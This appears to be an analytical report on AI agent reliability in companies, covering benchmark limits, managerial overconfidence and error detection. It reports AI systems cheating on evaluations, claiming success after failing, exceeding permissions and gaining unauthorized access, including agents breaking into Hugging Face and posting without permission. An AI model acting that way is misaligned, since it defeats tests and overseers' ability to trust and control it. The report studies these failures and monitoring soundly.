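An agent can also score well by failing consistently. The researchers measure the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. The least accurate agent on the tracker therefore scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, higher than some agents that are right more than 60% of the time. Companies can use the score to compare how predictable agents are, but not to estimate how many cases an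 agent will get right.

The separate parts of the score are more informative. Most models now handle tool timeouts and errors well, and their stated confidence has moved closer to their real success rate. Many still do worse when someone merely rewords the instructions, especially on GAIA. Outcomes also continue to vary from run to run. Larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task.

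Agents also remain poor at identifying which of their own answers are wrong. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every case and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show which cases to check. On the customer-service tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that for most models, dropping the lowest-confidence cases improved accuracy no more than dropping cases at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. This is a problem for the common plan of having the agent handle high-confidence cases and pass the rest to a person.

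This single study is limited evidence because it covers only two tests, with one software setup for each, and no models newer than May 2026. In AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the researchers called their findings from an earlier version tentative. They have since corrected a formula that gave zero to any task with mixed results, and closed several ways for agents to look up the GAIA answers. The main finding held after both changes.

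### Longer tasks and stricter standards

How impressive an AI model looks depends heavily on how often it has to succeed. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, uses time horizons to show this. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, which may be very different from the time the agent takes. An 80% horizon is defined the same way, but for an 80% success rate.

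In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon on METR's list, at 14 hours 30 minutes. This is the length of task at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon was 1 hour 3 minutes, about one-fourteenth as long. METR has since corrected its method, which lowered recent estimates by up to a fifth, but a correction of that size would still leave a large gap between the two horizons.

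Few companies would let an agent work unsupervised if it failed one time in five. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each model about eight times per task and fits a curve relating the chance of success on a task to the logarithm of the time a human needs for it. Extending the curve through the two February figures gives a horizon of about 14 minutes at 90% success and about three minutes at 95%. These are rough extrapolations, since a few badly designed tasks could distort that end of the curve. METR uses software tasks, so the numbers don't carry over directly to refunds or purchasing.

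METR (2026) warns even more strongly about its latest estimates, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and considers none of them a robust measurement. The model often cheated during testing, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The 50% horizon is 11.3 hours (plausible range 5 to 40) if METR counts those attempts as failures, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) if it leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. A company therefore can't take these estimates as evidence that the model will do a long job unattended.

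OpenAI's experience suggests that AI agents often still need human help with long tasks. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's coding agents succeeded at more of its researchers' tasks in July than in January, across several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. These figures are approximate because OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. They still matter to companies hoping to save labor, because the interventions took up the time of people who know these systems unusually well.

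### How companies make unreliable agents useful

Companies can get value from agents despite these results because many of them keep the tasks short and give the agents little freedom. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed people who work on 86 systems in live or pilot use. Of the systems surveyed, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. By the formula above, an agent that gets 99% of steps right will complete ten steps without an error about 90% of the time, and a person then looks at the result.

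In 16 of the 20 cases studied through interviews, people had set the sequence of steps in advance, and the agent carried out each one. One system prepares requests for insurance approval by checking coverage, then medical necessity, then risks. Another investigates software faults and writes a report for an engineer, but has no permission to change anything. About half of the surveyed systems serve the company's own employees, who can spot a mistake more easily than customers can.

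Even so, developers named reliability as their main difficulty. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no formal set of test cases and relied on expert feedback, comparisons between versions and monitoring. This is partly because many results are hard to check quickly. Developers can test a coding agent's program right away, but an insurer may not learn of a mistake until it loses money.

The study probably overstates how careful companies are with agents. Its interviews and survey drew heavily on the researchers' professional networks, and it ended in November 2025. Since then, agents have become more capable, and some companies may have loosened the limits they set. The study does show that one company's success with an agent is weak evidence for giving another agent more freedom. The first agent may work because it takes only eight steps and an expert reads everything it produces.

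### What goes wrong when systems act

Once an AI system acts, failures other than hallucinations become more prominent. ChatSee (2026), which sells software for detecting AI failures, analyzed more than 10,000 failures and classed fewer than 10% as hallucinations. The largest group, 31.1%, consisted of cases where the system seemed to be helping but never solved the problem or never passed it to a person. For example, a bank customer reports suspicious activity and gets a polite reply, but no human looks at the report.

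ChatSee also reports that failures in carrying out actions have risen 62% since the second quarter of 2024. Companies now use many more agents, so the rise doesn't mean that agents are getting worse. ChatSee drew its cases from public reports, published datasets, its own research and other sources, and it warns that they don't show how common each failure is in the market.

Independent evidence supports a similar conclusion. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 types of failure, with some incidents belonging to several types. They separated cases where a person took part at every stage (low autonomy) from cases where the system made decisions and acted on them itself (high autonomy). The table shows six of the types.

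| Type of failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| System went beyond what the user asked | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| User couldn't tell where information came from | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| Nobody noticed the error before it had an effect | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| Error was visible, but too late to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| User couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the system | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
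| System kept using permissions beyond their original purpose | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |

Low-autonomy and high-autonomy systems differed most in how much time people had to intervene. Both went beyond the request equally often, but the consequences differed. A low-autonomy image tool asked to make a portrait look more professional changed the subject's skin color, while a high-autonomy agent asked to find cheap eggs bought a dozen.

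The researchers warn against treating these counts as rates, because they cover only incidents that became public. A small mistake in a thousand invoices may never be discovered, whereas a deleted database makes the news, which probably explains why unnoticed errors appear less common at high autonomy. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) collected 22 incidents that every automatic check had missed in a single live agent system. Some agents even report success when they have failed. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioner raised the problem of reasoning errors, such as an agent announcing that a task is complete although the output has failed its checks.

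Controlled tests avoid the bias toward newsworthy failures. In the Princeton study's customer-service tasks, the most common rule violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. For the most accurate agent on the tracker, an AI judge found no violation in 99% of tasks. At that rate, the hypothetical refund agent handling 600 cases an hour would still break a rule in about six of them. In tests in 2026, models also went beyond what their users had permitted.

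### What newer models change

AI models have improved so quickly that some well-known failures are poor guides to current systems. Companies can now reasonably expect dependable work on short, well-defined tasks, particularly where software can check the result, as with small pieces of code that come with tests. The ServiceNow results show that AI can also dependably handle some routine operations in business software, but a company has to find out which ones. Agents can also be dependable enough to prepare material for experts to approve. Teams in the study by Pan and colleagues said that even agents taking minutes to respond were about ten times as fast as people. The evidence of reliability is much weaker for long tasks, unclear instructions and payments that nobody checks, and test scores may overstate how reliable systems will be in practice.

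A company that abandoned an AI project in 2024 because the model couldn't follow its refund policy might succeed with the same project today. But Pan and colleagues found that a new model can break an agent that worked with the old one, because developers had fitted the instructions and tests to how the old model behaved. Some teams keep older models running alongside newer ones for this reason.

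A new model can have a higher average score than the old one and still fail on tasks the old one did correctly. Suppose a company has 100 equally common types of task. Its old model always fails on ten of them, so staff handle those ten and the model does the rest without review. A new model gets nine of the ten right but fails on four types that used to work, so its score rises from 90% to 95%. If the company leaves its procedures unchanged, 4% of all cases now go wrong without review, up from zero, and staff spend most of their time on the nine types the model could now handle.

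To find such changes, a company has to compare the two models task by task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) offers a simple method, which is to run each task several times, sort the tasks by whether the agent always, sometimes or never completes them, and compare the number of successes on each task before and after a change. A task that falls from five successes out of five to three would be a warning even if the average had gone up.

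## How the confidence forms

A company without a task-by-task record of an AI system's performance has to judge the system by things such as published test scores, a pilot and the impressions of staff who have tried it. Each can make the system look better than it is, even if everyone involved is honest and careful.

### Test scores and the tasks users meet

An AI system can answer one question well and fail on another that looks almost the same. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) shows how this unevenness can make test scores too optimistic. He models all possible tasks as points on a line. The system has the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between from the nearest known points on either side. Its estimates are worst in the middle of a gap between known points, and the average error within a gap is proportional to its length.

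A test with one question per gap weights every gap equally. Users bring tasks from anywhere on the line, and long gaps cover more of it, so users land in them more often. Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long spans. Averaged over the distance walked, the span length is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters.

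How much this matters depends on how unequal the gaps are. The coefficient of variation (CV) measures that inequality as the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. Both kinds of span differ from the 5-meter mean by 3 meters, so the CV is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. In general:

**average gap in use = average gap × (1 + CV²)**

For the bridge, that gives 5 × 1.36 = 6.8 meters, as before. Gans then defines reliability as the error a user can tolerate divided by the error the user should expect. Relying on the system for everything pays off only if this ratio is at least 1. Since the expected error in use is 1 + CV² times as large as on the test:

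**reliability in use = reliability on the test ÷ (1 + CV²)**

Suppose the walker can tolerate an average span of 6 meters. Reliability on the test is 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2, which is good enough, but in use it is only 6 ÷ 6.8 = 0.88, which is too low. If a better system halves every gap, reliability rises by 1.2 on the test, to 2.4, and by 0.88 in use, to 1.76. The gain in use is 1/(1 + CV²) of the gain on the test, or about 74% here. If the known points lie completely at random along the line, the CV is 1 and the gain in use is half the gain on the test.

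The shrinkage applies to this ratio, not to the percentage fall in errors. In the example, the expected error halves both on the test and in use. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that a new model makes half as many errors, but a buyer who relied on the test would still underestimate how many remain. If every span is halved, the walker is still on the longer spans for 80% of the way, which may be why systems with much better scores still fail in surprising places.

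This is theory, and a company can't directly measure the gaps in a commercial model. A company whose customers mostly ask routine questions may also see the opposite effect, meeting fewer weak spots than a difficult public test contains. Still, the theory implies that a company can avoid this bias by testing on a random sample of its own cases, because the sample includes hard cases as often as they come up in daily work.

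### Why the best pilot disappoints

A pilot can provide that sample if it resembles the real work, but demonstrations often don't. In *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Dan Adika, who runs WalkMe, which sells software that helps employees use other software, describes a bot that could look up an employee's salary and request a bonus. The bot worked well in the demonstration, but a company's security chief would object that nobody may access salaries that way.

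Even realistic pilots can mislead a company that runs several and scales up the best one. If a company runs ten pilots of 100 cases each, and every system has a true accuracy of 85%, chance alone will make the results differ by a few points. The best of the ten will score about 90% on average. A company that picks that system will expect 90% and get 85%, because luck raised the top score even though every pilot was measured correctly.

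If the systems really do differ, the one with the best pilot is probably better than average, but by less than it appears. A standard correction moves each result back toward the average:

**expected true rate = average + s × (pilot result − average)**

Here s is the share of the variation between pilots that comes from real differences rather than chance. Suppose the true rates average 85% with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 100 cases per pilot, chance adds a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, so s is about 0.41. A system that scored 93% in its pilot then has an expected true rate of about 88%. With 1,000 cases per pilot, s rises to 0.88 and the expected true rate to 92%.

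Running much larger pilots is expensive. It is usually cheaper to retest only the winner on new cases before scaling it up. The second score is free of selection bias because the company didn't use it to choose the winner.

Success stories from other companies can also mislead a board. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), a survey of 2,000 technology chiefs, puts the return on AI investment in 2025 at about 250% for the top organizations and −20% for the bottom ones. Companies with high returns have more reason to talk about them at conferences, so a board that learns about AI from those talks will expect too much.

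An inflated pilot score can also affect managers' judgment long after the pilot ends, because they combine the expectations it set with their impressions of the live system.

### Misjudging one's own gains

Working with AI every day doesn't necessarily correct such errors. The best evidence is a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. Fortune (2025) reports that they did 246 tasks from projects they were already working on. The developers picked the tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, so any systematic difference in time should come from the AI and not from easier tasks.

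Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. If a manager relied on such estimates for work that would take 1,000 hours without AI, he would count 200 hours saved when the team had spent 190 extra.

The slowdown found in the first trial is probably out of date. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 and collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (between 38% less and 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (between 15% less and 9% more). Both ranges include no effect.

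METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real speed-up is probably larger. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put some off too. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

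Some of this had already happened in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The participant also thought it would be wrong to cite the result even three months later, because newer models needed much less guidance.

These problems weaken the estimate of speed more than the finding about judgment. If developers held back the tasks where AI would have helped most, that could explain why the measured gain was low, but not why they misjudged the tasks they did submit. But the finding about judgment rests on only 16 people. As of May 2026, METR (2026) knew of no other study that had compared self-reported and measured gains for the same people on the same measure.

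METR's own survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April 2026, suggests another way to overrate AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median increase in the *value* of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher can quickly build an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs. Counting all the time it would have taken without AI as time saved overstates the gain.

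Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents put the increase in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could look at public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase. METR's own employees, most of whom presumably knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also contain too many enthusiasts.

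All this evidence comes from developers, researchers and other technical workers, and it covers efficiency gains but not how quickly companies contain errors. It still gives companies good reason not to measure savings by asking employees how much time they saved. Practitioners may judge how well the company controls its AI better than executives do, and still overestimate how much time it saves them.

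Confidence gained with chatbots may also be unjustified with agents. Lichtenberg reports that in WalkMe's survey of 2,037 American workers, 90% felt confident using AI, but only 24.6% said it works on the first try. Half had spent more time getting AI to do a task than the task would have taken by hand. A worker can reasonably be confident in a chatbot that needs three attempts if he can see the bad answers and discard them, but an agent that pays refunds loses money if its first attempt is wrong.

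### Executives who asked ChatGPT

Using AI may make executives more confident in their own judgment too. In an experiment described in Harvard Business Review in 2025, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders showed more than 300 managers and executives Nvidia's recent share price and asked them to forecast it a month ahead. Half then discussed the question with colleagues and half consulted ChatGPT, after which everyone could revise their forecast. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts turned out worse than the other group's. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT's detailed, authoritative answers reassured people, while colleagues supplied some skepticism.

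The experiment is much weaker evidence about accuracy than the number of participants suggests, because all of them forecast the price of one share over a short period. A sharp rise in that price could have made the optimists look like the better forecasters. The finding that confidence rose doesn't depend on the share price, so it is more secure. But nobody in the comparison worked alone, so the difference between the groups could come from colleagues making people more cautious as much as from ChatGPT making them bolder.

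The executives also did not have to judge an AI system's reliability or their ability to contain its errors. The result is most relevant to a manager who asks a chatbot whether a planned AI project is sound. Showing the plan to a skeptical colleague as well would take little effort.

### Why firms hire and keep overconfident people

Companies also choose whose judgment to rely on. Espitia models why a firm may prefer an overconfident manager. In the model, the firm and the manager agree on how often each situation occurs and how often each piece of evidence appears. They can disagree only about how much a piece of evidence should change the manager's beliefs.

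One of Espitia's numerical examples can be applied to an AI rollout. Suppose the right size for the rollout is either 0 or 10, with equal probability, and a pilot points to the right answer 80% of the time. Only the manager can interpret the pilot, and he dislikes big changes in either direction. He would want 3 when the firm would want 0, and 6.3 when it would want 10. The firm's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen size and the right one.

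| Who decides | Size after a bad pilot | Size after a good pilot | Firm's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, without the pilot's evidence | 5 | 5 | 25.0 |
| Well-calibrated manager | 3.7 | 5.7 | 20.1 |
| Overconfident manager, who treats the pilot as certain | 3 | 6.3 | 17.9 |
| Firm, if it could interpret the pilot itself | 2 | 8 | 16.0 |

The well-calibrated manager allows for the 20% chance that the pilot is misleading, which moves his choices closer to the middle when they were already closer to it than the firm wants. The overconfident manager makes no such allowance, which partly offsets his dislike of change. The firm therefore does better with him and has no reason to replace him or correct his beliefs.

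For jobs that involve watching for danger, the model can lead to the opposite conclusion. In Espitia's example, the risk manager of a nuclear power plant agrees with the director about what to do when danger is high but wants to relax precautions too far when it seems low. The director should then hire someone underconfident, who won't read too much into a reassuring signal. By the same reasoning, a company might want an overconfident person to launch an AI agent and an underconfident one to supervise it. It would be in trouble if the person who launched the agent also supervised it.

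The overconfident manager says he is certain, but his evidence is right only 80% of the time. The firm in the model knows this and hires him for what he will do. A real board may instead treat his certainty as a forecast and set aside nothing for the one case in five in which the pilot was misleading.

Espitia's model shows how overconfidence could survive in a well-run firm, but not that companies choose their AI managers this way. It assumes that a firm can see exactly how confident each applicant is and can choose from a wide range of applicants. Companies may also promote confident people simply because they make a good impression.

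### Pressure from the chief executive

A company can also act confident when the people running its systems are not. Between January and April 2026, IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed technology chiefs in 33 countries and regions, mostly at large organizations, with average revenue of $14.4 billion. Of the respondents, 80% said they have a mandate for AI transformation directly from the chief executive. But 70% said teams deploy technology faster than the IT department can track, and only 11% felt completely prepared for the number of agents they expect within a year. Two-thirds said they are accountable for AI systems they don't fully control.

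At least 69% of these technology chiefs therefore had such a mandate without feeling completely prepared. They aren't obviously overconfident. Any overconfidence may lie with the chief executives, or with no individual, because each manager assumes someone else has checked. Personal incentives probably add to the pressure. CIO Dive cites a survey by Writer, which sells AI to businesses, in which 61% of executives said they feared losing their job if they failed to lead their organization through the AI transition. An executive with that fear has little reason to tell the board the company isn't ready.

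These organizations averaged 54 agent incidents a year. IBM defines an incident as a case where something unintended or harmful happened and a person had to correct it. About nine a year at the average organization (17%) were high severity and took more than four hours to contain. Of these high-severity incidents, 37% exposed data or breached security and 33% caused failures that spread to other systems.

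Fifty-four incidents a year is suspiciously few for so many agents. The organizations expect to have an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, which IBM says is 38% more than today, so they now average about 1,200. IBM also says each agent makes hundreds or even thousands of decisions a day. Even at 100 a day, 1,200 agents would make about 44 million decisions a year, or roughly 800,000 for every detected incident. In tests, even the best agents make mistakes far more often than once in 800,000 decisions. Many of the decisions may be trivial, and companies may not log small corrections as incidents, but a gap this large suggests that many errors also go unnoticed.

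### Built-in control and fewer incidents

IBM's survey also found that organizations with built-in control had 25% fewer incidents than those that depend on people approving decisions. Built-in control is IBM's term for software that itself limits what an agent can do, logs its actions and can stop it. IBM estimated how mature each organization's governance was from seven features, including clear ownership, access limits, monitoring, a way to override the agent and a procedure for undoing its actions.

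These controls plausibly help, but the IBM Institute for Business Value warns that its findings are associations, not proof of cause. The organizations with built-in control also had 18% higher operating margins and 16 times as many agents. Profitable companies can afford better engineers, cleaner data and newer systems, any of which could reduce incidents without the controls.

The number of agents makes it even harder to credit the controls alone. If the 25% refers to total incidents, an organization with 16 times as many agents and three-quarters as many incidents has about one-twentieth as many incidents per agent. A difference that large suggests that its agents do simpler work or that it defines agents more broadly. On the other hand, closer monitoring could turn up more incidents, so the true benefit of control might be larger than 25%.

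A company could test this itself by introducing the controls in a random half of its teams first and comparing incidents between the two halves. It would need to monitor both halves equally well. IBM sells software for governing AI and would benefit from a positive result, so an independent test would be more convincing than another survey.

### How near misses come to look like safety

If 17% of the 54 incidents a year in IBM's survey took more than four hours to contain, about 45 took less. A company that has dealt with 45 incidents quickly will naturally come to believe it is good at containment, and it may be right about the kind of error it has been catching. But errors that people notice quickly are also the easiest to contain, so the company can't tell much from that record about how it would handle an error that looked like normal work.

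Some of those incidents were probably near misses, meaning errors that could have done serious damage but happened not to. Each one shows that the system can make such an error, but people easily remember the good news that it did no harm, especially if they already wanted to expand the system.

A short run of harmless errors is weak evidence that serious ones are rare. Suppose an agent has made 20 errors, all harmless. If one error in ten were serious, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing 20 harmless ones in a row. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100 is serious, a company would need to see about 300 errors, all harmless, and that many errors would itself be a cause for concern.

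The consequences of an error may also depend on circumstances unrelated to the agent. The agent that restarted a server while three other services were using it would have done little harm on a quiet night. After 20 restarts on quiet nights, engineers might have concluded that restarts were safe and stopped reviewing them, even though they had evidence only about quiet nights.

Harmless errors can also lead a company to loosen its limits. It might raise an agent's refund limit from $50 to $500 after six months without a serious loss, even though the $50 limit was what prevented serious losses. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a similar process the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights and came to treat it as acceptable because those shuttles returned safely.

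Companies can guard against this by recording the loss a near miss could have caused as well as the actual loss. If an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong colleague, for instance, the record should include what would have happened if the file had gone to a customer. Such estimates are rough, but without them the company will record the loss as zero.

### Misjudgment or gamble

Companies may also understand the risk and accept it because waiting would be worse, whereas the explanations above all assume that they misjudge it. *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2026 KPMG survey in which 62% of American technology leaders said that pressure to deliver quickly and cheaply had forced trade-offs in areas including security. These leaders knew they had given something up. In IBM's survey, 77% of organizations said AI adoption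 is already outpacing their governance, so they must also know about the problem.

Competition can make it worthwhile for a company to deploy an AI agent that it expects to lose money on. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of gaining a company $4 million and a 20% chance of losing it $20 million. On average, deploying it would lose the company $0.8 million. Deploying is still the better choice if waiting would cost the company $2 million in business lost to faster rivals. An overconfident company that put the chance of success at 95% would expect to gain $2.8 million from the same agent. Both companies would deploy it, so an outsider couldn't tell from that decision alone which one was overconfident.

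Forecasts recorded before deployment would most directly distinguish a company that knowingly gambled from one that was overconfident, and would also distinguish overconfidence from bad luck. If the true chance of a large loss were 20%, the gambler would have forecast 20% and the overconfident company 5%. Across many such projects, the overconfident company would suffer large losses four times as often as it expected. The forecasts need to be private because a company has reason to sound confident to investors, and made in advance because after a failure it has reason to claim that it knew the risks.

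Even without forecasts, a company's preparations give some evidence of whether it misjudged the risk or took a calculated gamble. A company that expects a large loss one time in five should set money aside, buy insurance where it can and practice shutting the agent down, while one that expects no trouble will see little point in doing so. The missing risk estimates in IBM's later survey with Censuswide and the untested agents in Optro's report fit misjudgment better than a calculated gamble. They aren't conclusive, because a company in a hurry might knowingly skip the preparations.

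Researchers could also compare companies that face different amounts of competition. If companies are gambling because they fear their rivals, a regional water utility with no competitors should deploy similar agents more cautiously than an online retailer. If companies instead overrate the technology, the utility should deploy them almost as readily. The comparison would have to allow for regulation, which also makes utilities cautious.

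An executive who judges a risk accurately may still make a bad bet for the company. If he fears losing his job for moving too slowly, he may deploy an agent he knows is risky, because the company would bear most of the loss if it failed. To detect this, a board would need to ask him for his estimate of the odds of failure as well as his plan, and make sure he wouldn't be punished for an honest answer.

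## Noticing that something has gone wrong

Under the loss formula, every hour an error goes unnoticed adds to the damage. Companies learn of errors mainly through automatic alarms, reviews of sampled work, employees who run into them, customer complaints, and reports from outsiders. All five work best on errors that look odd and often miss those that look like normal work, such as a wrong refund with the usual amount and paperwork.

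### Automatic alarms

Software for monitoring agents mostly records how the system ran. According to Young, the records usually include a trace of each step, the response time, the cost and a grade for output quality, sometimes given by another AI model. An alarm based on these records will go off if an agent slows down or runs up a huge bill. But if the agent quickly and cheaply refunds a customer who isn't entitled to a refund, only the quality grade could reveal the error.

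A company can also put an alarm on totals. Suppose the hypothetical refund agent, which handles 600 cases an hour, normally pays half of them. The hourly count will vary by chance around 300, with a standard deviation of about 12. To limit false alarms to about one a month, the company might set the alarm at three standard deviations above normal, or 337 payments in an hour. A fault that wrongly pays 5% of all cases raises the average to 330. The alarm then has about a 30% chance of going off each hour, so the company would wait three or four hours on average for it to go off.

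A fault that wrongly pays 0.5% of cases adds only three payments an hour. The alarm would go off about every two weeks instead of once a month, and staff would probably take it for another false alarm. If a fault wrongly refuses as many customers as it wrongly pays, the total number of payments stays the same and this alarm can't detect the fault, however large it is.

The company could make the alarm more sensitive, but a threshold of two standard deviations would produce a false alarm about every two days, and staff would soon stop investigating. Adding up small deviations over several weeks works better, but real refund rates change with seasons, sales and faulty products, so a slow rise could have many causes other than an error.

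### Checking a random sample

A reviewer who reads a random sample can find errors that nobody thought to build an alarm for. If the company samples 5% of the refund agent's cases, the reviewer sees 30 an hour, which at two minutes each is a full-time job. The average wait for the first catch is:

**hours to first catch = 1 ÷ (cases per hour × share sampled × share wrong × share of wrong cases the reviewer recognizes)**

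| Share of cases the fault affects | Wrong cases in the sample | Wait if the reviewer recognizes every one | Wait if the reviewer recognizes one in three | Wrong refunds by then (one in three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 an hour | 40 minutes | 2 hours | 60 |
| 0.5% | One every 6.7 hours | 6.7 hours | 20 hours | 60 |

The last column is the same for both faults because a fault that is a tenth as common takes ten times as long to find but does a tenth as much damage per hour. At $40 per error, the company loses about $2,400 either way before the first catch. It could halve that loss by doubling the sample or by helping the reviewer recognize twice as many errors. These figures are averages, and about one fault in 20 takes more than three times the average time to find.

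The loss would be as small as $2,400 only if the agent made no errors except those the fault causes. Suppose it normally gets 2% of cases wrong. A reviewer who recognizes one wrong case in three then catches about 4.8 a day before the fault appears. A new fault in 0.5% of cases raises that to 6.0, but the daily count normally varies by about two in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the company needs about 22 days of counts. By then, the fault will have produced about 1,600 wrong refunds, at a cost of $64,000. The company could detect a fault in 5% of cases by the same standard in about ten hours.

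Recording the type of each error, not just the total, can shorten the wait a lot. If the agent usually misreads dates and a new fault causes double payments, the first double payment will stand out, and the wait falls back toward 20 hours. This doesn't help if the new errors look like the old ones.

Reviewers may also disagree about what an error is. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people separately checked the same 60 outputs of an AI application and agreed on 83.3% of them. They would have agreed on about 74% by chance, because both approved most outputs. The published figures imply that one reviewer found fault with 12 outputs and the other with six, but that both found fault with only four of the same ones.

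A company can use such overlaps to estimate how many errors its reviewers miss. The second reviewer found four of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that he catches about one error in three. If the six he found are a third of the total, there were about 18 errors, and both reviewers missed about four of them. The method assumes that every reported error is real and that the reviewers miss errors independently. Errors that look like normal work tend to escape both reviewers, so the true number is probably higher. With only 60 outputs, the estimate is also very rough.

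Random samples are least useful for failures that are rare and serious. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company reviewed 141,006 test runs of its models and found six in which a model had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. A random 5% sample would have missed all six about 74% of the time.

### Staff, customers and outsiders

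Employees notice errors in work they know well. The Starbucks workers who complained about the stock tool had the cartons in front of them, so they could see that it had confused two kinds of milk. Office staff often have nothing similar to check an AI's answer against. If a company gives a job to an agent and reassigns the people who used to do it, it loses those most likely to recognize a mistake.

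An employee's observation also has to reach someone who can act on it, and the time to notice runs until that person understands it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team saw some of its agents posting messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May 2026. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant the team's observation was. Six days later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

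Customers mostly report errors that hurt them. A customer wrongly denied a refund will often complain, but one who gets money by mistake has little reason to. Complaints might therefore never reveal the refund agent's fault. Adjusting the agent to reduce complaints could even make the fault worse, because the agent would probably pay more people who have no claim. Some customers also can't tell that an answer is wrong, as happened with Air Canada's chatbot.

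Outsiders can find errors only in work they can see. In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government on the software that automates welfare penalties. According to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), the report contained three academic references that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found the errors. Emails from DEWR, the employment department that commissioned the report, show that it forwarded a journalist's questions to Deloitte and demanded an answer the same day. Deloitte acknowledged the use of generative AI in a corrected version, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*.

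Rudge could find these errors because he knew the subject and anyone can look up a court case. Nobody outside a company can look up its refund records.

Public errors can also go unnoticed if nobody monitors for them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so even a simple alert on the number of edits would have gone off.

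### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

A reviewer may read a wrong answer and still approve it. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's 1997 review, *Humans and Automation*, distinguishes between misuse of automation (relying on it too much) and disuse (neglecting it). False alarms often cause disuse. A company can have both problems at once if its staff ignore the alarms but trust the agent too much.

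In its summary of the research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias causes. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. A refund reviewer makes the first kind when he approves a bad payment because the agent recommended it. He risks the second kind if he opens only the cases that the agent marks as doubtful, because the agent may be confident in its worst decisions.

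Laziness only partly explains why reviewers miss errors. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, which attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention. It makes sense to check a system less closely when it is usually right, because that frees time for other work. If 199 cases out of 200 are correct, a reviewer can go most of a day without finding an error. A more reliable agent may therefore make fewer errors, but reviewers may miss more of them. Language models add to the problem because their fluent explanations make their advice more credible.

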